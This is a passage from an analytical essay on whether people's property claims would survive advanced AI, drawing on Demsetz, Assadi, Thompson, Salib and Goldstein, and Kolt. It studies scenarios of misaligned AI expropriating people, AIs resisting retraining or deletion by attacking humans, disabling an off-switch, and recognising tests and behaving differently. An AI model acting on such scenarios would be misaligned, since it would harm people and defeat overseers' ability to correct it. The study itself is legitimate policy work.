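In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967), the economist Harold Demsetz argued instead that people create property rights once the benefits exceed the cost of setting up and policing them. His main example was the Innu hunters of Labrador and Quebec. While they hunted mostly for their own food, one hunter's catch made little difference to another's, so nobody had much reason to divide up the forest. The fur trade then made beaver more valuable and overhunting more harmful. By the middle of the eighteenth century, families had their own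 hunting territories, where they benefited from leaving some animals to breed. Hunters on the plains had less to gain from dividing the land because their prey roamed too far.

If Demsetz's theory is right, AI might increase the amount of property in the world, because cheaper monitoring would make it practical to own things that nobody bothers to fence off now. But the theory explains why a resource such as a forest has an owner. It does not show that the present owner would keep it, since a new owner could also have good reason to manage it well.

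### The argument that human claims would fail

Some people who expect superintelligence hope that shares in an AI company will one day buy them moons or galaxies. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, thinks such shares would protect nobody, not even billionaires. *On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that property rights are "entries in government databases" that hold only because an owner or a state backs them with force. On this argument, a superintelligence would have more force than any state, so it would not need to honour the entries, just as the Spanish did not need to leave the Aztecs their gold. The post adds that even an AI that respected the letter of the law could talk people into signing everything away.

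The premise about force is hard to dispute, but it shows only that a superintelligence could take what people own. The post includes a thought experiment meant to show that it would. The AI can keep the universe and do as it likes with it, or hand it to humans, obey them and perhaps be replaced by a later AI. Almost anyone in that position would keep the universe, but the thought experiment assumes that the AI wants things for itself.

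The blogger Scott Alexander questioned that assumption in a reply below the post. He agreed that people would get nothing if AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend, but he also described one possible scenario, among many, in which it behaves as intended. OpenAI publishes a specification for how its models should behave, and Alexander expects future versions to require AI to serve its users, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board. If developers can make a superintelligence follow such a document, policymakers could ask it how to get through the transition safely. Money and property might then carry over, partly because the people in charge are rich and partly because nobody would have time to replace the whole system.

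Other commenters doubted that AI would follow the document so faithfully, since current models still sometimes cheat at programming tasks. Another worry was that a chief executive could quietly rewrite the document so that the AI served him alone. Alexander thought this would be hard to hide, because the executive would need very able accomplices and months of work, and earlier safety teams had quit and founded competitors instead of going along with their employer. He compared it to a hospital director trying to get the staff to poison patients he disliked. A further commenter replied that a whole company could favour itself over the rest of the world without any internal plot, an objection that Alexander's comparison does not answer.

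Even on Alexander's path, people would keep their property only as long as the law let them. An AI that never stole could still obey a legislature that taxed land based on what it would earn as a data centre. Someone whose flat could hold several hundred server racks might owe more in a month than she had ever earned, and would legally lose the flat. *Dos Capital* points to a related tension in one forecast, which assumes that private claims will last indefinitely but also calls for heavy taxes on wealth.

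The last step in the argument is that AI could take property without force by outwitting its owners. For example, an AI might offer a retired teacher a complicated exchange of her shares for a stake in a new fund, with a clause on page 300 that makes the stake worthless. A court that checked only whether her signature was genuine would uphold the deal.

But the law already protects some people who can't bargain as equals. Children, for example, can own houses and shares that trustees manage for them, and the trustees answer to a court if they cheat. Courts can also cancel a contract obtained by fraud. An adult could rely on an AI adviser in the same way, though the adviser would have to be loyal to her and about as capable as the AI on the other side. A cruder remedy would be to bar owners from transferring certain assets, such as shares. Nobody could then talk an owner into giving them up,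 but she also couldn't sell them when she needed money. These remedies would make it harder to outwit people, but they all depend on AI systems obeying the courts.

### Whether AIs would keep a convention that includes people

If there were many AI systems, they would have property disputes with each other. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that these disputes could protect people. Alaska's wealth, apart from federal property, is worth roughly 1 trillion dollars, and the other 49 states could easily seize it by force or by amending the constitution. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because every other owner would then fear being next, and would stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone, even if human labour had become worthless. His proposal to give AIs property rights raises separate questions,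 but the argument about fear applies to any AIs that rely on secure claims. He defended it in an AXRP podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026).

Suppose AIs hold 99 percent of all wealth and people hold 1 percent. Taking everything would raise the AIs' share from 99 to 100 percent. If doing so also added more than one percentage point to each AI's risk of losing all it had, the AIs would be worse off on average. As the human share shrinks, a weaker fear of losing their own wealth would be enough to deter the AIs from taking what people have left.

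*On Owning Galaxies* answers that AIs could respect one another's property and still ignore people's. Humans make elaborate contracts with one another but ignore the boundaries that dogs mark on trees. This seems to me the weak point of the Alaska comparison. Any state could be the next Alaska, but no AI could become human, so each AI would have little to fear from a rule that protected only AIs.

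Assadi recognises the problem and considers three rules that could replace the present one. Property might belong only to a single superintelligence, only to agents with superhuman powers of coordination, or only to AIs. He doubts the first because he puts the chance of AI rapidly improving itself, with no new chips or outside data, at 5 to 10 percent. He expects AIs to join the human economy gradually and then be bound by its rules. Part of his evidence was that AI systems then struggled to book flights and could not fully replace junior programmers. That evidence is already dated, since AI systems now often finish day-long software tasks.

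He thinks superior coordination would not be enough either, because AIs would still hide information from one another and struggle to guarantee that they would keep agreements. He notes that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet does not rob him. But Amazon and the ice cream seller are subject to the same courts, so the example does not show what Amazon would do if it controlled the courts.

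He replies to the third rule that a split between AIs and humans is only one of many possible divisions, and that alliances of both may be more natural. The fear of being next would also be stronger if AIs expected newer models to overtake them, because an ageing AI might see the treatment of obsolete humans as a preview of its own. This would protect people only if AIs thought such treatment depended on usefulness rather than on being human or machine.

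Distance would also make it hard to enforce ownership of a galaxy. If an aggressor seized one, the news might take millions of years to reach nearby galaxies, according to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). The threat of punishment would then be a poor deterrent, even among AIs that wanted to uphold the convention.

### What happened to earlier owners

The French Revolution offers some evidence on whether a society can take one group's property and keep everyone else's secure. In August 1789 the revolutionary assembly declared property an "inviolable and sacred" right. In November it took over the land of the Catholic Church, which made up between 6 and 10 percent of the country, and began to sell it. From 1792 the state also confiscated the estates of people who had fled abroad. Buyers kept their purchases even after the monarchy returned in 1814. In 1825 the government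 set aside a nominal sum of about 1 billion francs in bonds to compensate the exiles and their heirs.

Both sides of the argument can draw on this case. The confiscations spread from the Church to the exiles within three years, much as Assadi would predict. But they did not destroy private property in France, and the new owners' claims proved safer than the old ones. The king who compensated the exiles had been in exile himself, and people who lost their property to AI might have no such ally.

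The Bolsheviks went much further in Russia. As Assadi recounts, between 1918 and 1921 they nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' produce and abolished private trade. The economic historian Alec Nove put the output of large-scale industry in 1921 at about a fifth of its 1913 level. It is hard to say how much the loss of property rights contributed, since Russia had also gone through a world war and a civil war. The collapse gave the government a reason to restore some kind of property, and in 1921 it allowed private trade again. But the collapse gave it no reason to restore old claims, and it did not return the big factories to their former owners.

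Claims can also fade without any single act of confiscation. The economists Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti used surnames to link families in Florence's tax records of 1427 with taxpayers there in 2011. They estimated that people whose surname ranked at the 90th percentile for earnings in 1427 earned about 5 percent more in 2011 than people whose surname ranked at the 10th. For property wealth, the gap was about 12 percent. It is remarkable that any trace is left after almost six centuries, but these gaps are small compared with the differences in wealth that once separated the families. Surnames are also an imperfect guide to descent, and families pass on skills and connections as well as property, so the study can't show that any particular property claim survived.

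Old wealth can fade when new wealth outgrows it. Beren (2024) notes in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that industrialists started with much less than landowners but soon overtook them, because factories earned higher returns than land and were easier to expand. People's property claims could likewise hold through an AI boom but come to represent a small part of the economy.

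In all these cases, the new rulers or the newly rich still needed most people to work. Assadi points to Tasmania as an example of what can happen without that need. He considers it the most plausible case in which taking everything clearly served the takers' interests. British colonists wanted the island's land and had little use for the people living on it. After a short war, the colonial government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island in the 1830s, and only 47 of them were left in 1847. (Many Tasmanians today descend from Aboriginal people who lived elsewhere, mainly in sealing communities.) Conquerors in other places often took less. For instance, some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, partly because the British relied on Indian princes to help them govern.

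### What a stronger party gains by holding back

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson models how far that kind of need could protect people from a superintelligence. He assumes that the AI gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that people own. He then asks whether the AI would buy the zinc or steal it, making people weaker at each step of the analysis.

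At first, governments can still punish an AI that steals, but they will do so only if punishment costs people less than tolerating the theft. Suppose a misaligned AI wants some zinc that people own, and that punishing it and recovering the zinc would cost 30. If the theft would cost people 50, the AI expects to be punished, so it buys the zinc. If the theft would cost them only 20, the AI expects no punishment and steals it. A misaligned AI might therefore respect large claims and ignore small ones, unless people found an inexpensive way to punish many small thefts together.

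Thompson next supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that it has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival's territory if the local AI takes too much. The AI may then prefer to "skim", taking little enough that they stay. This protects people and equipment better than it protects land, since farms and mines can't be moved. The protection fails if the rivals agree not to compete.

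In the third case, people cannot leave. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure dictator benefits when his subjects prosper because he can tax them year after year. An AI that took everything would leave people with little reason to produce more zinc, so it might choose a moderate tax.

The same calculation decides between restraint and full theft in both of these cases. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything now, and s the smaller amount it can take in each later period, once people have fled or stopped producing much. Let T be what it gets in every period if it only skims or taxes. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value the AI puts today on one unit that it will receive next period. Restraint is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Theft is worth S now plus s in every later period. The AI holds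 back if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left-hand side is the discounted loss of future output that theft would cause, and the right-hand side is what the AI gives up today by holding back. With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the condition is δ × 90 ≥ 60, so δ must be at least about 0.67.

| δ | Value of taking everything | Value of taking 40 each period |
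|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 |
| 0.67 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers have proposed designing AI to care only about the short term, to make it less likely to seek power. Thompson warns that this could make a very strong AI more predatory.

But patience also depends on what the AI could do with the zinc in the meantime. If it can invest resources at a rate of return r per period, one unit next period is worth 1/(1 + r) today, however long the AI expects to live. A δ of 0.67 corresponds to a return of 50 percent. If each period is a year and the AI can double its resources annually, its δ is 0.5, and it does better to take everything at once and invest it, unless what people produce for it grows about as fast. In Hanson's em economy, which doubles every month, even an immortal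 AI would have very little reason to wait for people's taxes. The rapid growth that many people expect from AI could therefore make restraint less attractive.

Thompson is mainly concerned with catastrophe, but people could avoid catastrophe and still lose their property. In the second and third cases the AI never buys anything, because it always gains more by skimming or taxing. People keep their zinc only to the extent that it suits the AI, so they have lost the security against expropriation on Honoré's list. They are close to Hume's weaker species, which holds its possessions by permission. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning covers slavery, in which the AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education whenever that raised their output. He also suggests that the AI might bind itself to fixed tax rates or a fair procedure, as some kings did, to encourage people to produce more.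 That could restore something like property, though it would be the AI's own policy.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take from people and no interest in their future. He draws on the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People protect themselves by producing only enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. Suppose it values the zinc at 50 on delivery and would get 30 by ignoring people and using its time elsewhere. It will pay if its discount factor for the wait is at least 30/50 = 0.6.

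The result is ingenious because the AI trades even though nobody can punish it, but the argument relies on some generous assumptions. Thompson treats humanity as a single player, whereas real people would each be tempted to produce a little extra and hope the AI did not notice. The game also ends when people deliver the zinc, so the AI has no chance to take its payment back.

### Whether people would still be worth taxing

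All of these incentives rest on the assumption that people will keep producing something the AI wants. Thompson defends this assumption with the principle of comparative advantage, according to which two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can either make 100 kilograms of zinc or design 10 spacecraft parts, while a person can make 1 kilogram of zinc and no parts. The AI gives up a tenth of a part for every kilogram of zinc it makes, while the person gives up none, so the AI can gain by leaving some of the zinc to her.

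The example leaves out the food, housing and energy she needs to live, all of which use land and materials. If the land and energy that support her for an hour could instead run a machine that makes 5 kilograms of zinc, the AI loses a net 4 kilograms for every hour it leaves them with her. Comparative advantage ensures that her labour has some value, but not that this value exceeds what the same resources could produce without her.

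The problem also appears in Thompson's formula. He assumes that after a full theft, the AI gets less each period than it would by taxing, because people who have lost everything produce less. But an AI with good enough robots could work the seized land and mines itself. If that brought in 60 each period instead of 10, the condition would become δ × 40 ≥ 60, so δ would have to be at least 1.5. Since δ can't exceed 1, even the most patient AI would take everything. The AI gains from restraint only if T is larger than s, meaning that it gets more from people who keep their resources than it would from the resources alone.

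Thompson thinks an AI that needs nothing from people would have little reason to steal, and that if its activities harmed people, for instance through pollution, they might pay it to stop. But an AI that does not need human labour may still want the land people live on and the energy they use. People would also have to pay it with something it valued and could not simply take. Ownership for someone with nothing like that to offer would depend on AI systems obeying human law or keeping a convention that included them.

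## AI systems as owners and parties to contracts

Some scholars think the best way to protect people's property from AI is to let AI systems own property too. Under current law, an AI system is property and has no savings of its own, so it gains nothing from courts that protect savings. If it could earn, save and sue, it might come to depend on the same courts and registries as everyone else.

A legal person is an entity that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It doesn't have to be human or conscious. A company, for example, can own a warehouse, sign a lease and take a supplier to court, but it can't vote. Legislators can grant some legal rights and withhold others. Federal law bars noncitizens from voting in American federal elections, but American courts still enforce their contracts. The law could likewise allow an AI system to have a bank account without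 allowing it to vote.

### What the law allows now

In the United States, whoever owns an AI system may copy, alter or delete it, and may keep whatever it earns. Several states have acted to keep it that way. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or enacted laws denying that AI can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*, thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer. As of June, bills were also pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

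Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar an AI system from being a spouse, a company director or manager, or the owner or controller of any property, according to the Ohio Legislature's analysis. Its sponsor told News From The States that courts must be able to hold a human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind." Under the bill, anything an AI system acquired would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". If a shop deployed an AI agent developed by another company and hired a freelancer to operate it, the shop, the developer and the freelancer might all claim the $10,000 the agent made.

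Laws that only deny personhood to AI may be avoidable. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that it will act on a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. The company would be the legal person, but the program would decide what the company bought and which contracts it signed. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for some time, so courts might not let this arrangement last. Ohio's ban on AI managers and controllers targets such arrangements more directly, but a founder could register the company in another state.

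### Trade as an alternative to war

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the present rules make a violent conflict between people and AIs more likely. They consider AGIs whose goals differ from their owners' and which might win a conflict with people but might also lose. A company that owns such a system wants all the value it can produce, so the company will retrain the system or replace it with one whose goals are closer to its own. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, and because the police and courts would support the company, it also has a reason to disable people in general.

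In the table below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the AIs and the second is the payoff to people.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by keeping the peace. If people keep the peace, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace too. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both kept the peace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

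Threats of punishment don't help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be deleted would help only in some cases. It would shift some value from people to AIs in the bottom-left cell, leaving, say, 1,500 for AIs and 3,500 for people. The AIs would then submit, since they would get only 1,000 by fighting, and people would go on exploiting them, since they would get only 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone. But this works only if the total to be divided is more than 4,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would give both sides more than their alternatives.

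A treaty between people and AIs would not help either, because a side that broke it and won would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time and sue if the buyer didn't deliver. In their model each side gains 3 from every completed trade. An attack ends the game, but trade can continue, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001. The rights change only one cell of the table:

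| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each (previously 3,000 each) |

Contract rights would be of little use to an AI without property rights, since anyone could take what it had earned. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent to those merchants could not recover their money, so they became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants. An AI would also need the right to sue people who damaged it (a tort claim), or buyers could threaten it instead of paying. Salib and Goldstein would withhold other rights, including privacy and a right to self-improvement, because an AI could use them to become much stronger, perhaps without people noticing.

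Even when AIs have rights, mutual attack (the top-left cell) is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. Cooperation is therefore not a dominant strategy, although Salib and Goldstein describe it as one. The rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side keeps the peace only if it trusts the other enough. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the conflict as this kind of game from the start.

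The amount of trust required depends on how much trade is worth. Let V be the total value of peaceful trade to one side, and p the probability it gives to an attack by the other. Trading is worth V(1 − p), and attacking is worth 1,000p + 5,000(1 − p). Trading is therefore better if

(V − 5,000)(1 − p) > 1,000p

If V is 6,000, each side will trade as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50 percent. If V is 5,100, a 10 percent chance of attack is enough to start a war.

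Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, and suggest that including it would only increase the number of trades needed. That is true only for a very patient trader. With the discount factor δ from the previous section, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At one trade a day, that threshold corresponds to a return of about 24 percent a year. An AI that could invest at a higher return would gain more by attacking, however long the trading went on. The numbers are only illustrative, and billions of trades could happen at once, so the real gains from trade might be much larger. But the result depends on how those gains compare with what an attacker could seize, which nobody knows.

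The evidence that trade promotes peace is encouraging but limited. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involved a group that could do all of the other's work more cheaply, as advanced AI might.

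Salib and Goldstein accept that the long-run benefits of their scheme depend on human labour remaining valuable to AIs. They think it could remain valuable if computer chips are what AIs lack most, because people don't need specialised AI chips to live. If AIs mainly lack energy, the scheme no longer protects people, because they use up what AIs want.

A companion paper, *AI Rights for Economic Flourishing* (2025), also defends the rights on economic grounds. According to the summary in Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the claim is that such rights encourage productive activity. Similarly, a person who keeps a restaurant's profits has more reason to run it well than one on a fixed salary. But the comparison holds only for AI systems that want something for themselves. If developers can train an AI to work as hard for its owner as it would for itself, paying the AI would not increase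 output.

### Giving AIs a stake in the system

As the previous section explained, Assadi's proposal relies on AIs' fear of losing their own property rather than on trade with people, who could live entirely on rent and dividends. He would give AIs the right to earn wages, refuse work and own shares, bonds or land once their goals are fairly consistent across situations. People would no longer own such AIs but could still own the companies that supply chips and data.

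In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan asked why anyone would pay to build an AI that could keep its wages. He suspected the proposal might secretly be a way to pause AI development. Assadi replied that developers could train AIs to hand over their wages, or the law could give the developer a share of each AI's income. Filan objected that if developers could train an AI to give away its wages, they could train it to do anything else they wanted, and property rights would hardly be needed to keep people safe. Assadi agreed this would be true if the training were sure to work forever, but he expects AIs' values to drift over many generations, and he wants the property system in place before they do.

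Filan also questioned whether the most capable AIs would have any reason to fear being the next to lose everything. He imagined a case where these AIs did 60 percent of all work, weaker AIs did 40 percent and people did none. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might go on strike if they saw people lose everything. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Conquest would be more tempting for AIs than for people, because Americans who conquered Alaska could not turn its land into copies of themselves. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land, and that AIs facing an attack could destroy their own machines first. He agreed that nobody yet knows how hard future computers will be to destroy.

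Filan also objected that people kill pigs without worrying about the example they are setting for future AIs. Assadi replied that animals do not respect one another's lives either, and that most people have never thought about what might replace them, whereas AIs would know that newer models were coming. But Filan noted that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, even though they think about such successors all the time. Fear of setting a bad example seems to be a weak motive when the victims can't retaliate.

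Filan suggested that each AI might have a small chance, perhaps 0.5 percent, of seizing property, and that the first seizure could set off others. If 200 AIs each had that chance independently, the probability of at least one seizure would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, though he thought AIs might police one another to protect the system. He put the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are rough personal guesses, but even he does not expect property rights alone to make people safe.

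### Whether AIs would end up owning nearly everything

Assadi expects AIs to control most property eventually, because they will earn more than people and invest what they earn. This could happen quickly. Suppose people start with 99 units of wealth and AIs with 1, and that human wealth grows by 3 percent a year and AI wealth by 30 percent. After forty years, people would own less than 1 percent of the total, although they would be more than three times as rich as at the start.

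Whether it would be bad for AIs to have a hundred times as much wealth as people depends partly on what people want to buy. Medicines and software might become very cheap, but land would not become more plentiful, and AIs could outbid people for it. Renters might then have to move, though homeowners could refuse to sell.

If a rule like Ohio's barred AIs from owning property, the earnings of a million AI agents would go to the companies and individuals responsible for them. This would keep the wealth in human hands and stop AIs from spending it on goals of their own. But very few people might end up with it, so the ban would not necessarily leave ordinary people with more.

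Wealth can also buy influence over the rules. Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about whether AIs should have political rights such as the vote. Companies can't vote, but Kolt notes that legal recognition helped them become powerful enough to shape the law, sometimes against the public interest. Even without the vote, very rich AIs could do the same by hiring lobbyists.

### Whether a far stronger AI would keep the bargain

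Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs that would run some risk by attacking. As an AI gets stronger, its payoff from a war with people rises from 1,000 towards 5,000. If human work also became less useful to it, it would gain less from each trade. If that gain fell from 3 to 0.03, the AI would need more than 166,000 trades to match an attack worth 5,000. Honest trade could speed up this change, because an AI that earned computing power that way would become stronger with every contract.

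*Against Coercion* (Assadi, 2026) proposes that each AI should own the computers it needs and its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and that nobody should be able to take them away. It argues that even a superintelligence would have reason to honor this agreement, because the agreement would protect it from other AIs as well as from people. This is a good reason if there are several superintelligences of similar strength, but a single dominant one would not need the protection, and Assadi concedes that property rights would do little to restrain it.

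People might keep some power over AIs that had rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that such rights are compatible with a procedure for shutting down a dangerous system. Human rights often conflict, and courts balance them against each other. For example, the police can arrest a violent man without ending anyone's right to liberty. An AI could likewise have a bank account and still face shutdown if there were evidence that it was planning an attack. Fair rules about when people may use the switch could also reduce the AI's reason to strike first. However, the switch would have to work, and a superintelligence might be able to disable it.

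### One bank account and a thousand copies

Courts can usually tell one owner from another easily, because each person has one body and each company has one entry in a register. But an AI system is software that anyone with access can copy. Suppose an AI translator has $100,000 in a bank account, owes $20,000 to the data centre that runs it and has agreed to translate fifty manuals for a publisher. If someone makes a thousand copies of it, there will be 1,001 systems with the same memories, goals and password.

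The bank could treat all the copies as the account holder. Salib and Goldstein point out that copies would act as a single decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate. Such copies could share an account peacefully, but their plans might diverge once they started working for different clients. A copy that wanted to spend the money on its own project would then have a reason to empty the account before the others did.

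If a court divided the money equally, each of the 1,001 systems would get $99.90. This rule would reward copying. If one of them made another thousand copies of itself before the division, it and its copies would receive 1,001 of the 2,001 shares, or just over half the money. If the debt to the data centre were split equally among the original 1,001 systems, the data centre would have to collect $19.98 from each. It would also be unclear which system owed the publisher its fifty manuals.

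A court might instead award everything to the original. But data centres often move a program by copying it to another machine and deleting the old version, so under this rule an AI could lose its savings when its data centre upgraded hardware. Asking which system grew out of the earlier one, as Rust does for institutions, would not help either, because all 1,001 did.

The most workable rule would probably be to register a company that owned the account, owed the debt and held the contract. Copies of the AI would be like the company's staff, so making more of them would not create more owners. If two such companies merged, the new one would take on the assets and debts of both, so neither could escape its creditors by merging. But the copies could still disagree about how to run the company. If they voted, one could win by copying itself. If one designated copy were in charge, anyone who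 secretly retrained it would control the money.

Copying also makes it harder to punish AIs. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs with wealth would have something to lose, so fines could deter them. But if the copies divided the money and one of them then committed a $1 million fraud to benefit them all, the guilty copy would have only $99.90 to lose. A court could make the whole group pay, but some copies might not have known about the fraud and might by then have little in common with the one that committed it.

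Assadi's argument also depends on there being many separate owners, each afraid of being next. If copies of one model with the same goals held most of the world's wealth in a million accounts, a register would show a million owners, but if the copies acted together, they would have little reason to fear one another. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to reproduce without oversight, partly because large numbers of cooperating copies could upset the incentives that Salib and Goldstein's model relies on. Enforcing that limit would require the ability to detect a copy running on any computer in the world.

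### AI systems that use and make the law

All these schemes depend on courts that people and AIs can trust, and AI is already changing how courts and legislatures work. Kolt, also a law professor, expects AI agents to become subjects of law in practice even if they never become legal persons. He describes a start-up whose founder leaves AI agents to research the market, design a product and write a pitch for investors. The agents might break a website's terms of use, copy a patented design or exaggerate the company's prospects. The law can't treat them as wrongdoers, and it may be hard to hold the founder responsible for acts that nobody supervised.

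Agents like these would also use the law. They might buy data under a contract, license a patent or want to sue a seller who failed to deliver. They can't bring a case in their own name, but they might pay a person to help. Some websites already let AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world.

AI systems have begun to help make law too. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a water-meter law that ChatGPT had written, and some US federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions. Kolt warns that an AI with influence over the rules that apply to it could write them in its own favour, for instance by loosening regulation of the cryptocurrencies it uses to trade.

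He also considers what would make an AI obey the law. Oliver Wendell Holmes, a future Supreme Court justice, advised in 1897 that anyone who wants to know the law should look at it from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about the consequences for himself. Fines and confiscation might control an AI with that attitude if it had property and could not escape or outwit the court. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that in a healthy legal system people also treat the rules as standards for judging their own conduct. An AI that did so would obey even when nobody could punish it. This would answer the earlier question from Searle's work of whether an obligation can motivate an AI system. But Kolt notes that AI systems often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so it would be hard to tell whether one accepted the law or was only acting as if it did.

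AI could make courts faster, but it could also make the law harder to live under. Kolt fears that rules might change too quickly for people to follow, that judgments might use reasoning nobody could understand, and that some standards might be impossible for humans to meet. For example, a court might find a small builder negligent for overlooking a risk that only a superintelligence could have foreseen. AI might also detect and punish every minor offence, which would make civil disobedience almost impossible.

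Kolt also expects most legal AI systems to rely on a handful of underlying models. In a contract dispute, the buyer's agent, the seller's agent and the judge's assistant might all be versions of the same model and share its errors. If the buyer was a person with no AI, she would have even less reason to think the court was neutral. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side keeps its contracts because it expects a neutral court to make it pay if it breaks them. If people stopped believing that courts were neutral, they would have less reason to trade with AIs.

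## Capital, labour and consumers when AI can fill every role

If a company owns an AI translator, economists count what the translator earns as income from capital. If the law let the translator own itself, as Assadi proposes, they might count the same earnings as a wage. The definitions of capital and labour matter because most predictions about who would be rich or poor after full automation start from the division between them.

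Labour is the work people do for wages, and capital is everything else that helps to produce things. In a bakery, the baker's working hours are labour and her oven is capital. Consumers are the people whose wants the bakery serves. The flour the baker buys is a cost of production, but the loaf a customer eats is consumption, which economists treat as the purpose of production.

An AI system could be capital, labour and a consumer. A firm can buy and run it like equipment, and it can learn a job and make decisions like a worker. If it had money and goals of its own, it might also buy things for itself. If AIs owned themselves and did all the work, labour's share of national income could be close to 100 percent even though no human earned a wage. The labels alone therefore don't show how people would fare, which depends on who receives the income and whether production still needs humans.

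### When the law counted people as capital

The distinction is hard to apply to slave economies. In 1860 almost four million people in the United States were legally property, and their owners could mortgage them, rent them out and leave them to their heirs. Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) puts the market value of enslaved people in the early United States at about a year and a half of national income. Piketty (2015) says he aims to study how different forms of ownership lead to specific structures of inequality.

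Suppose a plantation's crop sells for 100, of which 60 comes from the work of enslaved people and 40 from land and equipment. The owner spends 20 on their food and shelter and keeps 80. No one earns a wage, so labour's share is zero. If the same people were freed and did the same work for wages of 60, labour's share would be 60 percent, even though the land, equipment and crop were unchanged. Their food, which the owner had recorded as a running cost like fodder for a mule, would now count as workers' consumption.

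The law could change how accountants classified people without changing what those people wanted. Enslaved people resisted and escaped, and after 1865 many freed people left the plantations or worked fewer hours. If AI systems came to have goals of their own, a law that classified them as equipment would not remove those goals either.

The comparison between AI workers and enslaved people is limited because slaveholders could not manufacture people. After Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1808, the enslaved population grew mainly through births. A company can add AI workers as fast as it can obtain chips and electricity, and much of the argument that AI could cause extreme inequality depends on that difference.

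### Why capital might take almost all income

Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that inequality tends to grow unless governments redistribute heavily, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on it. Wars and spendthrift heirs occasionally interrupt this growth. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

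Trammell and Patel argue that in the past, capital needed labour. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer. When the rich bought more hammers, each hammer earned less and each worker earned more, so the accumulation of capital corrected itself. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. If the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but its price falls so low that they earn less in total.

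They also point out that inventors have mostly tried to save labour. If a hundred workers shared the work with a thousand equivalent robots, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent more efficient. Inventors' preference for saving labour suggests that labour has been the scarcer input.

Full automation would end this dependence. Trammell and Patel argue that it is enough for capital to be abundant and for machines to be able to make at least a close substitute for every good or service. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but production would not need them. Adding robots could then remain useful even if the number of workers did not grow.

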